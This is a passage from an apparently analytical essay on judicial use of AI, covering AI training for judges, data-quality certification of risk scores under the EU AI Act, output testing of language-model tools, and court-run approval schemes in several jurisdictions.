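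New York's interim policy is much stricter than Article 4. It requires all judges, and all other employees with computer access, to complete an initial AI course and continuing training (New York State Unified Court System, *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use*, 2025). None of them may use a generative AI product on a court device, or for court work on any device, before finishing the initial course.

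In June 2026 a consultant at the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that the Center was not aware of any state court system that had specifically mandated AI training for judicial officers. That seems to contradict New York's state mandate, which had been in effect since October 2025 and explicitly names judges. The Center may have overlooked it, or may have meant a rule written specifically for judges, whereas New York's covers the whole workforce. The four Californian mandates are consistent with the statement because they come from county courts, not the state system.

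New York's policy sets no minimum length, syllabus or test for the course. Its ban on untrained use covers only generative AI, so a judge who had not taken the course could still use a risk score. Judges also can't assume that an approved product suits a particular task, because approval under the policy means only that the product is technologically safe.

### Whether training improves decisions

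Most evaluations of training ask participants what they know or how confident they feel. Hale needs to know whether the judge will make fewer mistakes after training. Williams describes a suitable measure that combines how often a person accepts correct output with how often they catch incorrect output. Researchers have long used it in aviation and medicine.

Many judges probably start with little statistical knowledge. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges deciding whether to admit scientific evidence to consider factors including whether the method behind it can be tested and its error rate. The psychologist Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state judges about these criteria and published the results in 2001. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role in screening scientific evidence, but only 4% clearly understood error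 rates and only 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that it must be possible to prove a scientific claim wrong.

That survey is old, and it tested judges' explanations, not their rulings. It still suggests that judges can sincerely accept responsibility for assessing a method without knowing how.

The largest body of data on AI training for courts comes from Colombia. In the first half of 2024, about 1,400 judges and other court staff volunteered for a 50-hour online course that the Universidad de los Andes ran with the country's judicial council. Gutiérrez and Peralta surveyed them at the start, when 63% said they knew little or nothing about AI, and at the end, when 85% claimed moderate or high familiarity. The share who used AI for work rose from 34% to 56%.

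Participants also reported somewhat better habits. The share of chatbot users who used answers without checking them fell from 4% to 1%, and the share who verified and corrected them rose by 11 percentage points. But searching for case law remained the most common use, at 59%, even though chatbots are known to invent precedents.

These figures do not prove that the course worked. The first survey had 1,391 respondents and the second had 824, and the researchers could not match the two sets of answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from less enthusiastic participants skipping the second survey. Chatbots were also spreading quickly at the time, and there was no comparison group to show whether participants would have improved without the course. Most importantly, nobody tested whether participants had become better at finding errors.

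The increase in use could leave a court with more errors, even if it offered the training to reduce them. The share of participants using generative AI at work rose from 26% to 44%. If each user relied on it equally often, the share of uses with an undetected error would have to fall by about 40% to keep the number of undetected errors constant. The time saved may still justify the extra use.

Randomised trials outside the courts have measured accuracy directly, and their results are mostly discouraging. In 2025, Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru gave some high school students a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52% of the wrong suggestions. The text did not significantly reduce that share, and it led students to ignore more of the correct suggestions.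 Engel and Grgić-Hlača's strongest warnings about bail predictions had a similar drawback.

An earlier trial of a more specific lesson had better results. Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin (2022) tested tutorials for people who made decisions with help from a machine-learning model. An interactive tutorial about that particular model reduced over-reliance on it in cases unlike its training data, but only for people who were already good at the task. If judges respond in the same way, training will help weaker judges least.

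Longer courses may not solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. Doctors given advice from a language model that included deliberate errors scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for those who received only correct advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have prevented some mistakes.

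None of these trials involved judges, who have professional experience and must give reasons for their decisions. A court system could run its own trial by randomly choosing which judges take a course first. Both groups would then review the same practice files, some with planted errors, such as an out-of-date pending charge or a summary that omits a payment. The court would count the errors each group caught and the correct outputs it rejected, then repeat the test some months later to see whether any effect lasted. Practice files would also give judges feedback on mistakes they never see in their ordinary work.

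Training also cannot give judges information that nobody has collected. Williams studied the rules and guidance on AI in New York's legal system and found that they repeatedly call for error rates that do not exist. Institutions use training, checklists and human review instead, partly because training is easy to extend to everyone and shows that they are doing something. A well-trained judge will ask how often a research tool misses a binding precedent, and usually nobody can tell her. At least one judge has improvised reliability experiments while deciding a case.

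This problem is worse for language models than for risk scores, because a county cannot work out a language model's error rates from its arrest records. Even a judge with excellent training needs someone else to have tested the tool.

### Who designs the training

There is good evidence that training can change judges' rulings, but it comes from a course in economics. Between 1976 and 1999, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges taught this intensive course to almost half of all federal judges. The economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu compared judges' decisions before and after the course, using published appeal opinions and about a million criminal sentencing decisions. After the course, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often, decided economic cases more conservatively and imposed longer sentences. The course was popular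 with judges of all backgrounds and admitted them in order of application, so it is unlikely to have simply attracted judges who were already changing their minds.

The short course affected how long people spent in prison, but the study measured only the direction of rulings and did not assess whether they were right. Supporters of the course can say that judges had learned to notice costs they used to overlook, while critics can point out that companies and conservative foundations helped to pay for it.

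Training in AI could steer judges even if everything in it were true. A course on risk scores could focus on defendants who committed violent crimes after a judge ignored a high score, and never mention people whom judges jailed needlessly. A software supplier could teach judges how to get more out of its product but not when to stop using it. Jaitley and colleagues found that judges preferred AI tools built into established research services, and suggest that familiarity with the supplier may strongly influence this choice. Michele Neitz told Law360 that she founded a law and technology centre at San Francisco Law School partly because judges and lawyers lacked neutral, academic-style training.

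A government that wanted more people jailed before trial could pursue that goal less visibly by training judges than by passing a law. A court administration that has built its own AI system, as New Jersey's has, may also be reluctant to teach judges about the system's weaknesses.

One established safeguard is to disclose who pays for the training. Since 2007 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the US federal courts, has required the organisers of many privately funded seminars to disclose their funding sources before judges can accept expenses from them. The rule was written for expense-paid trips, so it may not cover a free online lesson from a software supplier.

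Who writes the course matters more. Judges and universities with no stake in the product could write the compulsory part, while suppliers explain only how to operate their software. The Council of Europe has written a model technology curriculum for judges that combines practical skills with an ethical, legal and critical approach. In the United States, Rodriguez and two other judges founded the Judicial Artificial Intelligence Consortium in early 2026 so that judges could teach one another, and about 350 had joined by June. Groups like this are independent of suppliers and governments, but they tend to attract enthusiasts. Defence lawyers and sceptical researchers should also help teach the courses.

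Courts should also publish their teaching materials. Hale's lawyer could then find out what the judge had learned about a score of 5 and challenge it at the hearing if it was wrong. Any final test should ask judges to interpret a score or find an error in a summary, not to decide whether to detain a particular defendant. Otherwise, whoever ran the course or used it to certify judges could influence rulings without any appeal court seeing it.

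## What a data-quality certificate can establish

A trained judge will ask how often a tool fails and where it was tested, but she has to get the answers from someone else. One possible source is a third-party certifier, a body independent of both the supplier and the court that examines a system and states in writing that it meets certain criteria. Quiniou (2020), in *Possible introduction of a mechanism for certifying artificial intelligence tools and services*, a feasibility study for the Council of Europe, noted that a body could certify a learning system's model, its data or its results. A data-quality certificate covers only the data that the developer used to build and test the system, so it would not reveal that the developer had put flawless data into a badly designed model.

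### The criteria and their legal status

The EU's criteria are in Article 10 of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 10* reproduces as amended in July 2026. The data behind a high-risk system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. They must also suit the place where the system will be used and the people it will be used on. The developer must consider where the data came from, how staff cleaned and labelled them, what they are supposed to measure, which biases could lead to discrimination, and which gaps remain.

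A recital in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* applies the same criteria to labels, the recorded outcomes that a model learns to predict. The label for Mr Hale's new-arrest score is whether police arrested each past defendant again before trial.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these rules and the duty to have trained overseers both take effect for court systems on 2 December 2027. Article 10 gives no figures for how many errors are too many, or how closely a data set must resemble the local population to be "sufficiently representative". An examiner therefore needs a technical standard or has to choose the thresholds.

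Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the international ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning as published. The third part of the series, which CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2025) summarises, contains requirements for managing and continually improving data quality. Meeting these requirements establishes that a supplier has sound procedures for finding and correcting errors, but not how many errors remain. Another part contains measures of data quality. iTeh Standards' *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* describes a European technical report that draws on those measures and relates them to the AI Act.

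The European standard written specifically for Article 10, prEN 18284, is still a draft. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*, it will define ways to measure how representative, relevant, complete and correct a data set is. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, Davenport (2025), who convenes the working group, outlines chapters on planning, raw data, labels, release, and maintenance, which includes retiring old data sets. The draft is confidential, so outsiders cannot easily judge it. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the committee hoped to send the draft to the European Commission by 15 June, before a public enquiry. Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July.

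The delay matters legally because suppliers that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act once the Commission has cited that standard in the EU's Official Journal. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December that the Commission had cited the first such standard, EN 18286, which covers quality management under Article 17, not data. EN 18286 failed to win enough votes in an enquiry that closed in January and drew 1,288 comments, but it was on sale by July, so the data standard could still arrive before December 2027.

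CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, have let AI standards skip the final vote after a positive enquiry. Comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version, so the first edition may contain faults that somebody has already pointed out. The drafting process has also drawn criticism, and in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in November, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make it more open.

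A judge who sees the words "certified data" should check which criteria the certifier used. They could come from the ISO/IEC series or from the certifier's own reading of Article 10, but not from a European standard for data sets, because none is finished yet.

### Examining the records behind a risk score

Suppose an American county asks an outside examiner to certify the data behind Hale's risk score. Article 10 does not bind the county, but the examiner can use it as a checklist.

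The examiner begins by writing down the intended use, because the same data can be good for one purpose and poor for another. For this score, the intended use might be to estimate the chance that police will rearrest an adult before trial if a judge in this county releases him. That wording excludes juveniles and sentencing. A certificate for COMPAS as a corrections tool would not have covered the judge's use of it in *Loomis*.

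Next, the examiner traces the data to the courts that supplied them. Courts keep databases mainly to run their cases, not for research. One court may record every missed hearing, while another leaves out those where the defendant was in hospital or in another county's jail. The developer also had to match people across databases to find out who was arrested again. This matching can miss a new arrest if a name is misspelt, or combine the records of two men who share a name and birthday.

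The examiner then picks 300 records at random, finds the original court files, and checks the outcome and every fact that affects the score against them. The supplier must not choose the records. If some files are missing, the examiner should report how many instead of replacing them with files that are easier to find, since badly kept files probably contain more errors.

Suppose all 300 records match their files. This limits how common errors are likely to be, though it doesn't rule them out. If a share *p* of all records is wrong, a randomly chosen record has a 1 − *p* chance of being right, and the chance that all 300 are right is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. With *p* at 1%, that chance is about 4.9%. A clean sample of 300 would therefore be quite unlikely if the error rate were above 1%, and statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. A shortcut for estimating this bound from a clean sample is to divide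 3 by the number of records checked, here 3/300, or 1%.

In a data set of 750,000 cases, an upper bound of 1% allows for as many as 7,500 faulty records. Errors scattered evenly would hardly change the weights, but the same number concentrated in a few counties or among young defendants could change them noticeably. The examiner cannot rule out such a concentration from the sample of 300 records. If only 30 of those records belong to people under 23, the upper bound for that age group is 3/30, or about 10%. To lower it to 1%, the examiner would have to check around 300 records of young defendants.

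The upper bound rises quickly if the examiner finds any errors. Three faulty records out of 300 give an estimated error rate of 1% and an upper bound of about 2.6%. The certificate should state the sample size and the number of errors, because "passed" could describe a sample with no errors or one with three.

### Missing records and missing people

Checking database entries against court files cannot reveal cases that never reached the database. To test completeness, the examiner has to pick court files at random and look for each one in the data. If 15 files out of 300 have no matching record, about 5% of cases are missing, and the examiner should find out whether they have something in common, such as coming from a courthouse that changed its software.

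Both tests treat the court file as correct. If a clerk recorded a defendant as absent from a hearing the defendant attended, the file and the database will agree, and the examiner will count the record as accurate. Comparing documents will not uncover mistakes like this, but interviews with clerks and defence lawyers may.

An accurate data set can still describe the wrong people, so the examiner also checks whether it is representative. This means comparing the defendants in the data with the people police arrest in the county by age, sex, race, type of charge and criminal record. A national data set may contain plenty of 21-year-olds but few from rural counties. Moore and colleagues argue that a system should report lower confidence when a defendant has an unusual criminal record and the training data contain few people like him. An examiner can identify groups with too little data in advance,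 and the supplier can then add a warning to reports on defendants in those groups.

The data also lack outcomes for people whom judges kept in jail. The examiner cannot fill this gap but can measure it. If judges in the contributing courts released 95% of people with a misdemeanour charge and 30% of those with a serious violent charge, the scores for violent charges are based on a small and probably unusual minority of the people who faced them.

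None of this work would catch the error in Hale's own report. Article 10 covers the data sets a developer uses to train, tune and test a system, but his out-of-date pending charge is in the court's live database. The county could have a perfect certificate and still give him a 5 instead of a 3. To find out how often that happens, the county would have to check a sample of its own recent reports against the files in the same way.

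### Accurate data and a misleading flag

A judge also cannot tell from the quality of a tool's data what a high score means in her court. A hypothetical tool flags 60% of the released defendants whom police later rearrest, and wrongly flags 15% of the rest. A certifier has rated its data excellent. Two counties adopt the tool, and each releases 1,000 defendants. Police rearrest 20% of them in the first county and 10% in the second.

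| | First county | Second county |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged and arrested again | 120 | 60 |
| Not arrested again | 800 | 900 |
| Flagged but not arrested again | 120 | 135 |
| All flagged defendants | 240 | 195 |
| **Share of flagged defendants arrested again** | **50%** | **31%** |

About half of flagged defendants in the first county are arrested again, compared with less than a third in the second. A flag therefore means a different risk of rearrest in each county, even though the certificate and the tool's error rates are the same.

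The difference comes from the base rate, the share of all released defendants whom police arrest again. In both counties, the tool flags 60% of defendants who are arrested again and 15% of those who are not, so a flag multiplies the odds of a new arrest by four. In the first county, the odds rise from 1:4 to 4:4, a probability of 50%. In the second, they rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%.

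A certifier could publish the 60% and the 15% and let each county combine them with its own base rate, which would be useful to a county with no study of its own. But this assumes that the tool's error rates are the same everywhere, and they may not be. If most repeat arrests in the second county are for shoplifting by people with no earlier record, a tool that relies on criminal record would flag far fewer than 60% of the people rearrested there. Local validation avoids the assumption by checking what the county's own flagged defendants did after release.

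### What rearrest measures

Police in the second county may make fewer arrests even if it has as much crime as the first. A judge deciding on bail wants to know whether the defendant will commit an offence, but the data record only arrests. Some people offend without being caught, and police arrest others for things they did not do.

This mainly harms the ranking of defendants when police catch a larger share of offenders in some groups than in others. If the share were the same everywhere, arrest figures would understate offending, but people with higher scores would still be more likely to offend.

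In another invented example, two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 released defendants, 300 of whom commit a new offence. Police patrol one neighbourhood heavily and arrest 150 of the 300. In the other they arrest only 60. The data show a rearrest rate of 15% in the first neighbourhood and 6% in the second, although defendants reoffend at the same rate in both. A model trained on these data will give extra points for any fact that is more common in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood.

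Unequal policing can affect a model's scores even if the model doesn't use addresses, because past convictions and pending charges also depend partly on where police look. It can also affect the outcome that the scores predict. The examiner could compare any number of records with the court files and find no errors, because police really did make those arrests.

Local validation would not expose the problem either, since it normally uses the same label. If the tool predicts a rearrest rate of 15% for people from the heavily patrolled neighbourhood and 15% of them are arrested again, the tool will be well calibrated for arrests, but that result would be misleading about offending.

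The problem can also reinforce itself. If judges respond to high scores by ordering closer supervision, officers will notice more violations among those defendants, and developers will train the next version of the tool on the resulting arrests. Article 10 requires developers to look for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs.

Developers still use rearrest because no complete record of offending exists, and arrest records are available quickly for nearly every defendant. A conviction is better evidence that somebody committed an offence, but it may take a year or more and depends on plea bargains and whether witnesses cooperate.

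A narrower label can reduce the problem. Moore and colleagues criticise risk scores that combine felony and misdemeanour arrests, since under US federal law judges must consider the nature and seriousness of the danger a defendant poses. Arrests for robbery usually start with a victim's report, while arrests for drug possession depend much more on whom officers choose to search. A score for serious violence should therefore be less sensitive to patrol patterns.

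But serious violence is rare, so the base-rate problem applies here too. If police arrest only 2% of released defendants for a violent crime and a flag again multiplies the odds by four, about 7.5% of flagged defendants will be arrested for one. A judge who jailed all of them would jail more than 12 people for each arrest prevented.

Article 10 requires developers to consider their assumptions about what the data measure, so a certificate can properly cover those assumptions. The examiner can state exactly which arrests count and over what period, and can compare arrests with victims' reports in different areas to get some idea of how unequal the policing is. If the gap is large, the examiner should describe the data as a good record of arrests but not certify them as a measure of offending.

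### Language models

Whether a language-model tool falls under Article 10 depends on whether its task makes it high-risk. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples for court software. A tool that drafts the reasoning of a judgment is high-risk, as is one that analyses the facts of a case to select precedents, but a tool that only arranges the events in the evidence into a chronology is not.

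By that reasoning, if Judge Rodriguez sat in Europe, the rules on data would cover his software when it drafts a ruling but not when it prepares a timeline. The distinction is understandable because a draft is closer to the decision, but a timeline that leaves out a payment can mislead a judge just as badly as a poor draft, and the judge is less likely to notice.

Even where Article 10 applies, a certifier usually cannot examine the training data, because suppliers such as Learned Hand build their tools on other companies' models. It is also unclear how the article applies to these suppliers. For systems that do not involve training a model, the requirements cover only the testing data, and a company that only adds instructions to a finished model might argue that it has trained nothing. The stronger reading is probably that the training data count too, because the system still depends on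 a trained model. On that reading, nobody without access to the model developer's data could honestly certify compliance.

Full access to the training data would help an examiner less with a language model than with a risk score. For a risk score, the examiner can compare each record with a court file and count the mistakes. A language model's training text may include novels, online arguments and passages that were accurate when written but describe statutes since repealed. An examiner could confirm that the text includes enough local precedents, or look for material that breaches privacy, but a judge could learn almost nothing about the next research memo from the text's overall error rate.

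Courts can test outputs instead, as Worledge and colleagues did for the Los Angeles debt tool. Williams argues that users need to know how often a failure occurs, how serious it is, and how likely they are to catch it before it does harm. Existing studies of legal AI have mostly measured only how often failures occur.

Williams also distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a binding precedent that the tool missed. Finding an omission means repeating the tool's work. A judge cannot do that for every case, but an examiner can do it for a few hundred files, which is the best reason for a court to pay for output tests.

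Suppose the examiner lists every payment in 300 debt files and then has the tool summarize each file. If every summary is complete, the calculation used for the risk score's records gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of summaries with a missing payment. A court that handles 20,000 similar files a year could still receive up to about 200 incomplete summaries.

The test files must also be new to the model. If a published judgment was in the model's training data, the model may reproduce the outcome instead of working it out from the file. Davenport's outline of the draft European standard includes the "semantic independence" of testing data, which suggests that changing a few words in a case from the training data would not be enough. Sealed or very recent files are safer. Williams calls for test harnesses, software for running evaluations on an institution's private data. A court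 could use one to test a tool without publishing its files.

Output tests have limits that an examination of the training data might not. They can easily miss rare failures. If a tool misreads a type of bank statement that appears in one file in 5,000, a random sample of 300 files has only about a 6% chance of including it. The results also apply only to the task, model version and instructions tested. Standards for these tests are incomplete too. In July, Portail Qualité listed the ISO/IEC guidance on the quality of generative AI's outputs and the standard on evaluating language systems as under development.

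### Expiry dates and local validation

A useful certificate lists its limits next to its findings. For Hale's score, it would include the courts and years the data cover, the number of records checked and errors found, the groups with too few cases, the exact label, and anything the supplier refused to show. It should also name the system's version, because a supplier could otherwise change the weights and keep the certificate.

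A certificate's expiry date should depend on what is likely to change. The PSA's list of points stays the same until somebody revises it, but conditions in the county change, so a certificate might last a few years unless police change their arrest policy or the court starts a new diversion programme. A supplier can replace the model behind a drafting tool overnight. Quiniou concluded that AI systems that constantly evolve need continuous monitoring. For a language-model tool, the certificate should lapse as soon as the model changes and remain invalid until the examiner has repeated the tests.

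A judge can use such a certificate to answer some of her questions about Hale, but she will need local figures for others.

| The judge's question | Data certificate | Local validation |
|---|---|---|
| Do the developer's records match the court files? | Yes, within the limits of the sample | No |
| Do the data include enough defendants like him? | Yes | Only for this county |
| Which outcome does the score predict? | Yes | No, it uses the same outcome |
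| How many people with a 5 are arrested again here? | No | Yes |
| Does the score overstate the risk for young men here? | No | Yes, with enough cases |
| Do arrests here reflect offending equally well for everyone? | Perhaps, if the examiner had other evidence | No |
| Is his pending charge still current? | No | No, she has to ask the prosecutor |

The county-specific figures matter most to the judge's decision, but small counties will struggle to produce them. Suppose a county releases 40 people with a score of 5 and police rearrest 16. The observed rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 26% and 55%. With 400 people and the same observed rate, the range narrows to between 35% and 45%. A small county could wait several years to collect that many cases, but the early ones may be out of date by then. It could instead combine its records with those of neighbours that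 have similar policing and rearrest rates. Until it has enough cases, Hale's report should give the judge the whole range next to his score.

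## Who vouches for a court's AI system

A certificate lets a judge rely on a check she could not have done herself, so it matters who did it. The supplier, the court buying the system, or an independent certifier can do the check.

| | Supplier checks itself | Court checks the supplier | Independent certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Everything except models it licenses from other companies | Its own case records, and whatever else the contract allows | Whatever the supplier agrees to show or the law compels |
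| **Expertise** | Knows the software, but often not the local law or records | Knows the law and the records, but rarely employs statisticians | Can hire both kinds of expert if it has enough clients |
| **Independence** | None | Independent of the supplier, but reluctant to find fault with its own purchase | Independent of both, unless the party it examines also chooses and pays it |
| **Who pays** | The supplier, which can raise its price | The court | Usually the supplier |

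Suppose Mr Hale's lawyer wants to challenge his score of 5 for new arrest. The developer can best explain why a pending charge is worth three points. The county has the records that could show whether the score overstates the risk for young men there. If both say the score is sound, the lawyer will want to hear that from someone with no stake in the answer. A court that relies on only one of the three will leave part of the challenge unanswered.

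### The Council of Europe's certification plan

The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, known as CEPEJ, considered certification of court software in unusual detail. In 2018 it adopted a charter with five principles for AI in courts: respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency, and user control. In his 2020 feasibility study for CEPEJ, Quiniou compared five ways to certify that a system follows them:

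- **The company that publishes the software assesses it.** This makes the company think about the risks, but Quiniou considered it insufficient by itself for courts and especially hard to reconcile with compulsory certification.
- **CEPEJ or a related institute assesses it.** CEPEJ could vet the assessors and limit lobbying, but it would have to set up and run a certification office.
- **Approved bodies assess it.** They have experience and could start sooner, although a voluntary certificate from them might carry less prestige.
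- **A monitoring program checks it continuously.** The program could notice changes between inspections, but somebody would have to build it and then spend a long time proving that it worked.
- **Several of these work together.** The company could write an impact assessment, approved bodies could check technical matters such as security, and CEPEJ could concentrate on human rights and discrimination.

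Quiniou modelled the scheme on the regulation of medicines. A Council of Europe directorate with about 400 staff runs the European Pharmacopoeia, which sets the quality requirements medicines must meet to be sold in 39 countries. The court scheme would have started with four or five people and hired more as applications arrived. He thought compulsory certification suited courts better than a voluntary scheme. Companies with the most advanced algorithms might refuse to hand over their source code for an optional certificate, but a compulsory scheme could demand the code and keep it confidential.

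He also suggested certifying judges. When a public body tests a tool that supports judicial decisions, the judges involved would take a course on how the tool works and how to question its proposals. The American field studies support treating the judge and the software as a pair, because a few judges improved on the tool's advice while most judges using the same tool made worse decisions than it recommended. But a certifier that could fail a judge would have some power over who hears a case, so it would have to belong to the judiciary or answer to it.

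Quiniou warns judges against constructing a different argument for the same result when they cannot explain a system's recommendation, or find only an irrational or irrelevant factor behind it. Under *Loomis*, Wisconsin judges who consider COMPAS must give independent reasons for a sentence. A judge who has already seen the score could satisfy that rule by constructing such an argument.

CEPEJ later adopted a questionnaire rather than a certificate. Its *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2023) has 29 questions that officials should answer before they acquire or build court software, and can answer again when they update it. Under its instructions, officials who cannot define the problem the software is meant to solve should reconsider deploying it. CEPEJ recommends that a supervisory group discuss the completed form, but no outside body has to verify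 the answers.

The questionnaire is still better than the self-assessment Quiniou rejected, because the buyer fills it in, and a court has little reason to overrate a product it has not yet paid for. The court can also require bidders for a contract to answer the questions, and then hold the winner to its answers.

Quiniou (2025), in *Report on the first use of the self-assessment tool for AI systems*, describes a 2024 pilot in four countries. Italy assessed GIADA 2, which assigns criminal cases. Spain and Estonia assessed speech transcription tools. France's Cour de cassation assessed software that removes identifying details from rulings before publication. None of these systems advises a judge on a decision, and participants from all four countries said some questions did not suit low-risk tools.

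Estonia reported that nobody had audited its training model for bias and that the model might misinterpret some dialects. France reported that its software had hidden foreign place names less reliably than French ones, which could disadvantage people living abroad. It said staff had since corrected this. Italy reported that its own team and outside auditors had found no bias.

But all four systems were already in use or on their way into use, so the pilot could not show whether the questionnaire would stop a bad purchase. The officials also had little to lose by admitting a fault in a transcription tool, while a company would have much more to lose by admitting one in a risk score it was competing to sell. Quiniou recommended trying the questionnaire on decision support and other high-risk systems. He also proposed asking whether a trade secret is likely to hinder an audit, which would have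 helped any court thinking of buying COMPAS.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

EU law leaves the assessment of high-risk court software to its supplier. Under Annex III of the AI Act, court software is high-risk if it is intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case.

The European Commission's other examples of high-risk systems include one that drafts decisions in small claims and one for repetitive cases that extracts the facts, finds similar rulings and suggests wording. The extraction step might fall outside the rules if a supplier sold it separately. Transcription, the removal of names and ordinary case assignment are not high-risk, so CEPEJ's pilot probably included no system the EU would class as high-risk. The Los Angeles debt tool probably would be high-risk, since it recommends whether to find that the creditor has met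 each legal requirement.

For example, a program that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and points out factual questions the draft does not address is exempt, but only if it does not suggest the answers. The exemption gives suppliers a reason to build tools that judges consult after forming their own view. That order worked better in the experiment with wrong legal advice.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a supplier could not avoid the high-risk category by promising that a judge will review every output. The reason, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, is that human involvement does not change what a system is for. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, and that the Commission had set no date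 for adopting them.

The supplier is the first to decide whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before selling the system and enter the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, simplified the database entry but let national authorities ask to see the reasoning.

If a court's AI system is high-risk, paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 43* requires its supplier to assess it through "internal control", with no outside body involved. The supplier checks its own quality management, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets the relevant rules. Quiniou pointed out in 2020 that the CE mark is the manufacturer's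 own declaration, not a certificate, and that it suits finished products better than systems that keep changing.

An outside body must assess a biometric system, such as facial recognition, if no official European standard or common specification exists or if the supplier has not fully applied one. Suppliers of court systems can assess their own products even without a standard. A company could check a tool that drafts criminal judgments against its own reading of "sufficiently representative" data and still attach the mark.

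According to Recital 125 of the Act, lawmakers limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because existing certifiers have experience of product safety, while uses such as judging or hiring carry different kinds of risk. This made some sense, since a body that normally inspects lifts or toys could easily give a risk score a meaningless certificate. But certifiers are unlikely to gain experience of court software if nobody has to hire them. The Commission can extend outside assessment to court systems later, after considering how well internal control works and whether enough competent bodies exist.

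A supplier that uses internal control can still be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, if it breaks its duties, and national authorities can demand its documentation and sometimes its source code. But these powers mostly matter after a system is on the market, and only if an authority has a reason to look. Oversight is weakest when a court administration builds its own software. It is then both provider and deployer, and nobody outside it has to examine the system before judges start using it.

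Like the rules on data, these duties were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. The European Union said it delayed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies needed to apply the rules. Until then, a court that wants an assessment has to ask for one in the contract.

### Approval by the courts themselves

In England and Wales, judges run the approval process. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) promises "strict safeguards and robust testing". Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued it in October. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, a steering group that he chairs must consider legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before a new product or use can go ahead. Judges may use only approved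 tools, which must store data in the UK, provide business-grade data protection and have web access switched off.

Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reports that pilots covered tasks including summaries, transcripts, chronologies and document analysis. The pilots also tested how reliable the outputs were and how much checking they needed. Once a tool is in use, the judge must review, verify and approve every output and "remains fully accountable".

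The three published conditions for approval concern security, not accuracy, as with New York's approval of AI products. Deccan Herald's *Justice in the time of algorithms* says the UK judiciary uses Microsoft Copilot inside its own secure environment. Nation.Cymru's *AI court errors would be 'too much for society to comprehend'* describes a review of a police decision to ban visiting football fans, which found that Copilot had invented a match that the police then cited in a report. Keeping the data in Britain would not have prevented that error.

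The steering group also answers to few outsiders. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports that the position statement calls the group the "sole route for oversight" of developing, piloting and deploying AI tools. The group also handles concerns about them. There is good reason to leave this oversight to judges, because a ministry that chose the software that summarises evidence could influence rulings in cases where the government is a party. But the group need not assess its own work, since judges could keep the final decision while somebody else tested the tools.

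Other court systems divide the work differently. The table includes Brazil's Resolution 615 of 2025, which the National Council of Justice adopted for Brazilian courts, and UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals*, published in December 2025. The Indian example is the policy Kerala's High Court issued in 2025 for its district courts.

| | Before use | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
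| **England and Wales** | The steering group reviews each new product or use, often after a pilot | Judges verify every output, and the group deals with concerns |
| **Brazil** | The court classifies the system's risk and assesses the impact of a high-risk system | The court monitors high-risk systems continuously and has them audited regularly |
| **Kerala, India** | The High Court or Supreme Court approves the tool | Courts log each use and how somebody checked it, and report faults |
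| **UNESCO (not binding)** | The court system considers whether it needs the tool and how it could affect human rights | The court system monitors and audits the tool |

Brazil is unusual in banning some systems outright. Its courts may not base a ruling on software that predicts reoffending from people's characteristics or behaviour. Hale's score would probably fall under that ban, even if its data were good. For permitted systems, the resolution created a national committee and requires courts to register their tools on a shared platform called Sinapses, so that courts can see what others already use.

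Kerala's log is instead valuable to appeal courts, because a court must record which tool somebody used and how a person checked the result. An English judge must verify every output, but an appeal court has no easy way to find out whether she did. Gujarat's High Court has also published a policy which, according to Deccan Herald, forbids AI for drafting orders or sentencing but permits it for research and "support in drafting". Judges may find it hard to distinguish drafting from support in drafting. The article argues that committees of judges, technologists and experts in data protection and ethics should follow each tool from the first proposal through to monitoring its performance.

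None of these court-run schemes routinely gives Hale's lawyer the test results for a particular tool. The lawyer can see from an approval that a committee was satisfied, but not how often the tool was wrong.

### How a certificate affects responsibility

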